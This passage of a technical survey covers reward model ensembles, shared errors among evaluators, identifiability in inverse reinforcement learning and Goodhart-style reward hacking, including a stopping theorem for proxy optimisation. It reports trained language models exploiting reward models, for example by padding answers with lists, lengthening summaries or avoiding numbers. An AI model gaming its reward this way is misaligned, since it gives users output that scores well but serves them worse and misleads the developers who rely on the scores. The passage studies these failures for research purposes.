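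Taking the lowest score did slightly worse than averaging here (88.3% with different pretraining), unlike in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments. That doesn't count much against unanimity, since the test measured the average quality of the chosen summaries, and a cautious rule gives up some average quality to avoid bad choices. A more serious problem was that every member of the ensemble scored some bad choices highly. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After training, they made up roughly half of the responses for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Models trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for error.

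### Disagreement as a warning

Later researchers have used disagreement mainly to detect unfamiliar responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures it as the standard deviation of the scores from reward models with different seeds or training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Developers often keep a language model close to a reference model during training on a fixed dataset, assuming this makes later training safer. But in this paper's experiments, a stronger constraint made the model exploit the reward model more when training continued on new responses.

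*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each response's score and picks the response with the highest result. This resembles the ellipsoid test, but it penalises the whole response rather than the change from a default. The method depends on the penalty being small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The paper trained the penalty only on school-level maths problems and also tested it on other maths problems and unrelated tasks.

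Which candidate is more accurate can also depend on what changes in the new situation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two ways to get a reward from the same starting model. An explicit reward model has an added part that outputs a score, while an implicit one scores a response by how much more probable it has become relative to a reference model. The implicit models were less accurate when the wording of responses changed, but did as well or better when the subject changed. A test with only one kind of change could therefore have given the wrong impression of which type was more reliable overall.

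In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They recorded how each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends".

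They then trained their own reward models on both, with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted, although larger datasets reduced it in some comparisons. This is what one would expect from the example with accuracy and length if the preference data contained little information about how achievement compares with relationships. The result also suggests that an ensemble built on a single language model would miss this disagreement, however many fine-tuning seeds it included.

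### Agreement from a shared error

In the earlier example with accuracy and length, five reward models that all start at (0, 0) all end at (1, 1), so they all reward extra length. If the right weights are (3, −1), all five are wrong, and you can't tell from their scores. They agree because they started at the same point and the data never tested length on its own.

Models can also share an error because they all learn it from the same data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such structural failures from underspecification. They cite a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so retraining with a new seed would have produced the same flaw. A feature that no candidate represents is a worse problem, since every candidate gives it a weight of exactly zero. The ellipsoid has no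 width in that direction, and an action that ruins the missing feature loses no value under any candidate.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the distinction precise. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models scores a response as its true quality plus an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the models and $u_j$ is specific to one. If the parts are independent and the specific errors have equal variance, then

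$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The common error doesn't appear in the second formula. High disagreement can therefore accompany a fairly accurate average, and low disagreement a badly wrong one.

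No statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish a good response from a bad one that every model overrates by the same amount, because adding any amount $h$ to a response's true quality and subtracting $h$ from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the errors of four real reward models were so correlated that averaging the models was only about as useful as averaging 1.5 independent ones.

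An error common to all the candidates can also make them unanimously approve a harmful proposal, and this becomes likely when an agent searches through many proposals. Suppose a proposal would lower the true value by 1, the common error $c$ has a standard normal distribution, and each candidate's own error $u_j$ is between -0.5 and 0.5. Whenever $c$ exceeds 1.5, which happens 6.7% of the time, every candidate approves the proposal, however many candidates there are. If an agent considers 100 such proposals with independent common errors, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%.

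Factual questions have known answers, so they give some idea of how common shared errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of language models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at a baseline rate of about 60%, as estimated by a regression. Picking at random among three wrong options would have given a rate of 33%. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points, and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

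In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model (90.5%). But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. An agent that answered only when all 15 agreed would therefore be wrong on at most 1.6% of questions, compared with 15.7% for the majority vote, but it would leave many questions unanswered.

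A unanimous panel is less reassuring on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares four models from two developers on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six (13%). When models from both developers chose the same wrong answer, they usually repeated it across attempts, so checking each model's consistency would usually not have exposed the error. The sample is small, and flawed questions could explain some of the overlap.

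An error shared by all members of an ensemble can be detected only with evidence from outside the ensemble. For a maths problem, that evidence can be the correct answer. For open-ended responses, Afrin and Shihab used two other reward models from different families as outside judges. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

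## Whether more evidence narrows the admissible set

Evidence can rule out candidate value functions as well as expose the errors they share. Whether ruling some out leaves the agent freer to act depends on which ones they are. The simplest case has two features, such as the length of the visiting season and the water level in the marsh.

### An arc of candidates

Suppose the candidates' gradients fill an arc of $\alpha$ degrees in the plane, with $\alpha$ below 180. The gradients in between are positive mixtures of the two outermost ones, so any direction that raises value under those two candidates raises it under all of them. These directions fill an arc of $180 - \alpha$ degrees.

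| Arc of candidates | Licensed share of directions | Guaranteed rate along the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 25% | 71% |
| 45° | 37.5% | 92% |
| 10° | 47% | 99.6% |
| 0° | 50% | 100% |

Narrowing the arc from 90 to 45 degrees raises the share of directions that are licensed from 25% to 37.5%. Even with certainty, the share would only reach 50%, because a single known value function still ranks half of all directions below the default.

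Suppose the trustees want to follow the wishes of the marsh's late owner, and they have a record of her choices. If she preferred one option to another, her gradient must be within 90 degrees of the direction from the rejected option to the chosen one, so each choice rules out the gradients on one side of a line through the origin. When these directions are random, $n$ choices leave an arc of possible gradients that averages $360/(n+1)$ degrees, by much the same argument as for the unknown weight between two criteria. Three random choices leave 90 degrees on average and seven leave 45, though three well-chosen questions would have been enough to reach 45.

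But if every recorded choice was about the length of the season, the first shows that she liked longer seasons, and the next thousand add nothing. She may have wanted the marsh much wetter or much drier, so the candidates still fill a half circle. The only change that is an improvement under all of them is a longer season with the water unchanged, which she had already endorsed.

The same effect is less stark for the ellipsoid of candidates from the last section, where the weight on the novel feature was ten times as uncertain as the weight on the familiar one. Unlimited data about the familiar feature would widen the wedge of licensed directions from 62.6 to 63.4 degrees, while halving the uncertainty about the novel feature would widen it to about 116 degrees.

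### What one demonstrator can show

Most research on identifiability concerns inverse reinforcement learning, where the evidence is a demonstrator's behaviour over many steps. At each step, the demonstrator is in some state, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A reward function gives each step a number. The demonstrator maximises the expected total, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each reward function gives every policy an expected total, so it can serve as a candidate value function.

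Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result. Let $R$ list the reward for each state, and let $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy $\pi$ and under a single action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when

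$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the expected total reward from each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that taking another action once and then returning to the policy never increases this expected total. These conditions are linear in $R$, so the rewards that meet them form a convex cone.

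Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes all behaviour optimal. This reward never blocks an action under the unanimity rule, since it rates every action as equal to the default. If the rule instead required every admissible value function to rate an action strictly better than the default, this reward would block every action.

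The demonstrator's policy is optimal under every candidate in the cone. So if the default is to follow that policy, the rule permits no departure from it in the same environment, however long the agent watches. If the default is something else, copying the demonstrator is at least as good under every candidate. Behaviour in one environment can therefore justify imitating the demonstrator, but not trying to do better.

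### Differences that never change a ranking

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A reward function's scale is as arbitrary as any value function's, and adding the same amount to every step of an endless task doesn't change how it ranks policies either. A less obvious example is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add

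$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted total, each potential gained on entering a state cancels when the agent leaves it or stays there, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount.

For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let the marsh have a potential of 10 when flooded and 0 when dry. Flooding it adds 9 to the reward, draining it subtracts 10, and each further step under water subtracts 1. If the trustees flood the marsh and drain it one step later, the discounted total of these changes is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. If they leave it flooded forever, the total is $9 - (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots)$, which is also 0.

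This cancellation holds only if the later agent uses the same discount factor. With the same bonuses and a discount factor of 0.5, flooding and draining adds 4 while permanent flooding adds 8, so a term that made no difference to the demonstrator now gives permanent flooding an advantage.

### Differences that matter in a new environment

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function can't be detected from each kind of data, even an infinite amount. One such change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One candidate reward function gives 1 for reaching either state, and another gives 10 for A and −8 for B. Both give the action an average reward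 of 1, so the demonstrator behaves the same under either. In an environment where the action always leads to B, its reward is 1 under the first candidate and −8 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, some undetectable change to the rewards can give the actions any average rewards. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state reached and have no limit on their size. In the example, if the chance of reaching A rises only from 50% to 51%, lowering the action's average reward to −100 would take a reward of about −5,000 for A. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the average must stay between 0.82 and 1.18. Limiting the size of rewards can therefore keep small changes of environment safe, but it doesn't help much with large ones.

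Even shaping can become harmful if the reward function depends only on the state and action. Suppose opening the sluice floods a dry marsh half the time. The average shaping bonus for opening it is then 4.5, and a candidate reward function may assign this bonus to opening it. If the sluice later silts up and no longer floods the marsh, the candidate still assigns 4.5 each time somebody opens it.

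Recent papers describe the ambiguity in this state-and-action form, for demonstrators who choose better actions more often but not always. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such behaviour depends only on differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so it can't reveal an amount added to all of them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and notes that rewards are also unconstrained wherever the demonstrator never goes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that make the answer unique. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead looks for rewards with a simple structure. A normalisation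 is useful for estimation, but an agent that used one to pick a single candidate would discard the others without evidence against them.

Comparisons between whole courses of action can show more than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues find that people who make mistakes can reveal more than people who don't. If the odds of choosing one option over another rise exponentially with the difference in reward, then a 73% preference means a difference of one unit and an 88% preference means a difference of two. Error-free choices reveal only the order, so three outcomes could be worth 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. The middle outcome is worse than an even chance of the best or the worst in the first case, but better in the second. However, the extra information from mistakes depends entirely on having the right model of them.

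A person's attitude to risk raises the same problem. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the reward is known and that the demonstrator maximises expected utility, where utility is an unknown increasing function of the total reward. They prove that two utility functions can both fit the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change.

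Suppose someone chooses €1,000 over €500. Every increasing utility function fits that choice, so observing it repeatedly wouldn't rule any of them out. But these functions can rank the options differently when the person must choose between €1,000 for certain and an even chance of €2,000 or nothing. If €0 has a utility of 0 and €2,000 has a utility of 2, the certain sum is better when €1,000 has a utility of 1.5, and the gamble is better when it has a utility of 0.5.

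### Several environments and several experts

Behaviour in a different environment can remove much of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the exact conditions for a demonstrator who chooses somewhat randomly, where $\lambda$ measures the randomness. The rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ in one environment are

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

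where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $v$ can be any function of the state. With 100 states and five actions, the reward function has 500 unknown numbers. The policy supplies 400 independent facts, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and 100 numbers remain free.

A second environment adds another unknown function, $v_2$, but the formulas for the two environments must agree on the reward for each of the 500 state-action pairs. This gives 500 equations in 200 unknowns. If the two environments are different enough, the reward is determined up to an added constant. Changing only the discount factor can also be enough.

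*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a condition that a computer can check. With $|S|$ states, the matrix of equations must have rank $2|S| - 1$, which leaves exactly one degree of freedom. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so a matrix that passes may still determine the reward poorly in practice.

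They also proved that no number of experts identifies the reward if part of the state, such as rain over the marsh, changes regardless of what anyone does. A candidate that values rainy days for their own sake predicts the same behaviour as one that doesn't, because no warden can make it rain. The disagreement matters only to an agent that can affect the rain, for example by seeding clouds, and the wardens' behaviour would give that agent no guidance.

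A few environments may be enough if the observer can design them. Amin and Singh prove that when the observer can choose any transition probabilities, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. For example, suppose the observer already knows the best and worst states, and scales their rewards to 1 and 0. In every other state, the observer offers the demonstrator a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst otherwise. The demonstrator stays if the state's reward is above $p$. A single experiment can offer this choice in all these states at once, each with its own $p$, halving the range of possible rewards for each. After ten experiments, each reward is known to within a thousandth. Lazzati and Metelli have a similar result for attitudes to risk, although it assumes that the observer sees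 all the optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards.

An agent often does not need to identify the reward function fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward can be safe to use in a new environment without being fully identified, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) requires only that the learned reward lead to roughly the same strategic behaviour as the true one, and finds cases where even this is impossible. Both goals are weaker than the unanimity rule's, because two reward functions can share an optimal policy and still disagree about whether an ordinary action is better than the default.

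### Values and irrationality

All these results assume that we know how the demonstrator turns values into behaviour. Suppose someone picks A over B in 80% of trials. She may value A more and make a mistake 20% of the time, or value B more and make a mistake 80% of the time, and we can't find out which by running more trials.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, so it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. Watching the person in more environments doesn't rule out any reward function, because a planner can specify what she does in each of them.

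The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't select the right one. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. These pairs all predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, with human biases | What the person values |
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Zero |
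| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 otherwise |
| The first planner, with the sign of its reward reversed | The opposite of what the person values |

The three middle pairs need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible. The paper argues that the first pair is more complex because it must specify, for example, that paying more after seeing a high number is a bias, while paying more for better chocolate is a preference. The last pair is about as complex as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

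A good reply to the claim that the first pair is more complex is that the behaviour human psychology produces is complicated too. If that behaviour comes from pursuing goals in a biased way, the shortest program that generates it might be one that describes the goals and the biases. The middle pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program and add something to it. A related objection is that the argument would also undermine physics, where someone could replace any set of laws with a list of everything that happens. But physicists can test laws by their predictions, whereas all five pairs in the table make the same predictions about the person and differ only in what they would have an agent do for her.

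The reply also leaves the reversed pair admissible. Suppose the minus signs add five bits to its program. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would make the reversed pair 32 times less probable than the first pair, so an agent that averaged over candidates could almost ignore it. The unanimity rule doesn't weight candidates by probability. If a reward function and its negative are both admissible, any action that is better than the default under one is worse under the other, so the agent can only take actions that are exactly as good as the default under both.

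So the rule needs an assumption that we can't infer from behaviour, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This would exclude the reversed pair, though not every strange pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They see some hope because people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions.

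### How often all the candidates agree

Given a model of the demonstrator, we can ask how quickly evidence settles new cases. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied a classifier that answers only when every candidate consistent with its data gives the same answer. If the candidates include the truth and the data contain no errors, every answer it gives is correct. Its coverage is the share of new cases that it answers.

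Average coverage for the arc of candidates is $(n-1)/(n+1)$ after $n$ random comparisons, or 75% after seven. The licensed share is half the coverage, or 37.5% after seven, because whenever the candidates all approve a change, they all reject its opposite.

For any list of $k$ candidates, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a bound for $m$ random examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

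The cases that some surviving candidate gets wrong form a region with no examples in it, since an example there would have removed that candidate. If a region holds at least a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases, the probability that it contains none of $m$ random examples is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $k$ candidates, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of survivors, and so at most $2^k$ such regions. Adding up their probabilities shows that the survivors' errors cover a share $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2^k e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With ten candidates and 1,000 examples, coverage is at least 99% with 95% confidence.

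Infinite sets can behave much worse, and Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, introduced in 2007, measures how much worse. Let $D(r)$ be the share of cases on which any of the candidates with an error rate of at most $r$ disagree. The coefficient is the largest value of $D(r)/r$. For directions in the plane it is 2, so if every remaining candidate is at least 99% accurate, they leave at most 2% of cases undecided. In a hundred dimensions, with directions spread evenly, candidates that are 99% accurate can leave about 25% undecided.

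In the worst cases, every remaining candidate is almost entirely correct, but the agent still can't act in any new situation. Suppose there are a million possible situations, and the true value function rates an action as an improvement in all of them. Suppose also that for each situation, some candidate differs from the true function only there. After a thousand observations, every remaining candidate is right about all but at most one situation. Yet the agent still can't act in any situation it hasn't seen, because for each one, a remaining candidate doesn't rate the action as an improvement.

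If the model is restrictive enough, evidence about some cases can settle others. In 2016, Fereshte Khani, Martin Rinard and Percy Liang applied unanimous prediction to translating sentences into database queries. Suppose each word contributes a fixed part of the query, and the system has learned the queries for "rivers in Utah", "lakes in Utah" and "lakes in Iowa". Adding the parts of the first and third and subtracting those of the second gives the query for "rivers in Iowa", so every model consistent with the examples must translate this unseen phrase the same way. Similarly, if value functions are linear, the known values of some changes determine the exact value of any sum of multiples of those changes.

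They also showed that the system needs to compare only two consistent models if it picks the second suitably at random. When the data don't determine an answer, two such models almost never give the same number. This shortcut doesn't work for the unanimity rule, which depends only on whether each candidate's gain is negative. Two candidates can assign different positive gains while a third, unsampled, assigns a loss.

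### Evidence that widens the set

As long as the agent's assumptions hold, error-free evidence can only remove candidates. But evidence can also show that an assumption was wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined a small problem with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. For every pair of discount factors tried, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced the experts' behaviour. An observer who assumed the wrong discount factors would therefore have had a single candidate and no sign that the assumption was wrong. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. In the paper's full set of test problems, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour, so the extra evidence would have left that observer with no candidates. To recover any, the observer would have to admit other discount factors and the reward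 functions that go with them.

Real behaviour often conflicts with the standard models of demonstrators. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their lab what they would do in a small five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten changed their choices according to how much they had already earned, which those models rule out. An agent that has been using such a model should readmit some of the value functions it discarded, and may lose some permitted actions because the readmitted functions don't endorse them.

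The agent may also notice a value that none of its candidates included, as the trustees did with grazing. Suppose the candidates' gradients have length 1 and fill an arc of 45 degrees, so that 37.5% of directions are licensed. The trustees then realise that their projects affect bats, but can say only that the weight on bats is between −1 and 1. There are now three dimensions, and the licensed share of directions falls to 16%. (For a convex cone of gradients with flat sides, the share is $(360^\circ - p)/720^\circ$, where $p$ is the sum of the angles between neighbouring edges, here about 243 degrees.) If the trustees could put no limit on the weight, they could make only changes that did not affect the bats.

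Evidence can widen the set even when every assumption is correct. In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, for candidates that are probability distributions, as in Bewley's rule. Suppose a bet costs £40 and pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads, so its expected gain is £10 under every candidate. Somebody also tosses a second coin, whose chance $p$ of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and reports only whether the two coins match. Under the candidate with chance $p$, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is now $p$ if the coins match and $1 - p$ if they don't.

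Either report therefore widens the probability of heads from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. The expected gain from the bet now ranges from −£40 to £60, so the unanimity rule no longer permits it. This happens because a match favours heads if $p$ is above one half and tails if it is below, and the candidates differ on $p$. Before the report, the expected gain was £10 under every candidate, so the rule permitted the bet. If the agent expects to refuse the bet after either report, paying up to £10 not to hear the report is acceptable under every candidate.

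## Optimising a proxy reward while every admissible reward gains

Developers usually train a reinforcement learning agent on a single proxy reward because nobody can write down the true one. If the admissible set contains every reward function reasonably close to the proxy, the agent could keep increasing its proxy reward for as long as its reward under every function in the set also rises, and then stop. How much it can improve before stopping depends on the geometry of its possible policies.

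### Policies as points and rewards as directions

A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with a visit $t$ steps ahead counting as $\gamma^t$ of a visit:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Every visit earns the reward for that state and action, so a policy's expected total reward is

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a) = \eta^\pi \cdot R.$$

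Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so we can treat a policy as a point and a reward function as a direction. The return under each reward function has the same gradient at every point, so the curvature that limited the size of a safe step earlier is absent. A direction that increases the return under every candidate reward function keeps doing so until the agent reaches the boundary of the set of achievable occupancy measures.

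It does run out, because the occupancy measures fill a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. The discounted visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the discounted visits that lead into it. With 100 states and five actions, an occupancy measure has 500 entries and must satisfy 100 such equations, which leaves 400 dimensions. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

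Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this picture to measure how far apart two reward functions are. They project both reward vectors onto the directions in which the polytope extends and take the angle between the projections. Projecting removes differences that never change how policies are ranked, such as those from potential-based shaping. The angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

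Suppose the marsh's warden spends each day on a school visit, an adult tour or paperwork. There is one state, so a policy is the share of days spent on each task, and the possible policies form a triangle. The proxy is visitor numbers and the true reward is income, each measured relative to its average across the three tasks.

| Reward | School visit | Adult tour | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors (proxy) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
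| Income (true) | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The cosine of the angle between the two rows is 13/14, so the rewards are about 22 degrees apart.

### No proxy is safe to maximise blindly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if the available policies include an open set (a region with some volume), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant.

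If the projected proxy and true reward point in different directions, then from any point inside an open region, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Let $a$ and $b$ be the projected proxy and true reward, scaled to length 1. A small step along $a - b$ changes the proxy by a positive multiple of $1 - a \cdot b$, which is positive, and the true reward by the same multiple of $a \cdot b - 1$, which is negative. The warden, for example, can replace some adult tours with school visits.

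It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because these sets also contain open regions. But if the set of policies is finite, a proxy can avoid reversing the true order. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the true order of two sets of rooms, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together.

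The first proxy fails too once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set containing policies with different visit counts allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows an exception when the visit counts all lie on one line. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for errors in an agent's model of how its environment responds to actions, where the guarantee for finite sets does not hold. An agent that calculates visit counts from a faulty model may therefore misjudge a step even if it has the right reward.

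These results show only that there is a pair of policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. An agent that improves the proxy may never make that switch. The unanimity rule also doesn't require an unhackable proxy, only that the change under consideration increase every candidate reward. Some changes improve both the proxy and the true reward unless the two point in exactly opposite directions.

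### How the path bends

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that the true reward first rises and then falls as the agent improves the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues explain this by following the path of steepest ascent through the polytope.

Suppose the warden starts by dividing the days evenly, which scores 0 on both rewards. The proxy rises fastest if he cuts paperwork and adds two school visits for every adult tour. Income must also rise on this first stretch, because the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. The stretch ends at an edge of the triangle, where he has no paperwork left to cut and spends 5/9 of the days on school visits and 4/9 on tours.

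He can now raise the proxy only by moving along the edge, replacing tours with school visits. Visitors rise from 1.56 to 2, but income falls from 1.44 to 1. The boundary has changed the direction in which he can move, while the proxy, the true reward and the angle between them have stayed the same.

In larger problems the path hits one boundary after another and bends each time. A bend can lower the true reward only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the boundary (11 degrees for the warden). Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit distance never increases along the path. Later stretches are therefore closer to perpendicular to the proxy, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

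### The stopping theorem

Suppose we know that the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$. Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which nothing in this set loses. Every reward function within $\theta$ ranks policy $\pi_B$ at least as high as $\pi_A$ exactly when

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_B) - J_{R_1}(\pi_A)}{|\eta^{\pi_B} - \eta^{\pi_A}|} \ \ge\ \sin\theta \; |M R_1|,$$

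where $M$ is the projection. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, and $|MR_1|$ is the largest value it can take.

The proof uses the earlier argument that no candidate in a cone loses from a move within $90^\circ - \theta$ of the centre. Dividing the left side by $|MR_1|$ gives the cosine of the angle between the move and the proxy, and the cosine of $90^\circ - \theta$ is $\sin\theta$.

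| Warden's move | Proxy gain per unit distance, share of maximum | Largest $\theta$ at which no reward loses |
|---|---|---|
| Even split to the edge | 100% | 90° |
| Along the edge to school visits only | 19% | 11° |
| Even split straight to school visits only | 65% | 41° |

To use the theorem, the agent checks each step of its path and stops before the first step that fails. Because the gain per unit distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent, later steps would fail too. The policy where it stops therefore has the highest worst-case reward of any on the path. With $\theta$ at 22 degrees, the warden stops at the edge, before income falls.

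The last row of the table shows that early stopping is stricter than the unanimity rule requires when the even split is the default. Every reward within 41 degrees, including income, ranks a year of nothing but school visits above the even split. Early stopping forbids that year because the last part of the path to it is worse than the best point reached so far.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe the policy with the best worst case when the agent isn't confined to one path. It maximises the part of the occupancy measure along the proxy, minus $\tan\theta$ times the part at right angles to the proxy. For the warden, this gives the same point on the edge.

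### What early stopping costs

To find out how common these falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, random transition tables with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then used two standard methods to optimise each proxy at increasing strengths.

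This gave 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of them the true reward rose and then fell. With the early-stopping rule there was no fall in any of them. But the rule also gave up a lot of reward:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
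| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover the two optimisation methods. Losses were smaller when $\theta$ was small, and in some runs stopping early left the agent better off, by as much as 62%. But in about four-fifths of the runs there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could not help and could do harm. The rule stops as soon as further optimisation would reduce reward under one reward function within $\theta$, even if it would still increase reward under nearly all the others.

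Setting $\theta$ too small removes the guarantee. If the warden believed that the true reward was within 5 degrees of visitor numbers, the move along the edge would pass, because the 19% in the table is more than $\sin 5^\circ$ (about 9%). He would end with an income of 1, the same as if he had never checked. Karwowski and colleagues confirm that in the worst case an agent with too small a $\theta$ does no better than one that maximises the proxy. If $\theta$ is too large, the agent only stops sooner than necessary.

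They suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of training data, or from occasional expert judgements of the true reward. The first method would be risky when the training data leave some direction untested. They also make a more promising suggestion, that the agent could treat a failed test as a signal to ask for more information about the reward, and resume once the answer has narrowed the set of admissible rewards. The warden would then need to ask only whether a school visit is worth more than a tour.

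The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so calculating the exact path is infeasible in a large environment. Estimates of occupancy measures from sampled behaviour are also noisy.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

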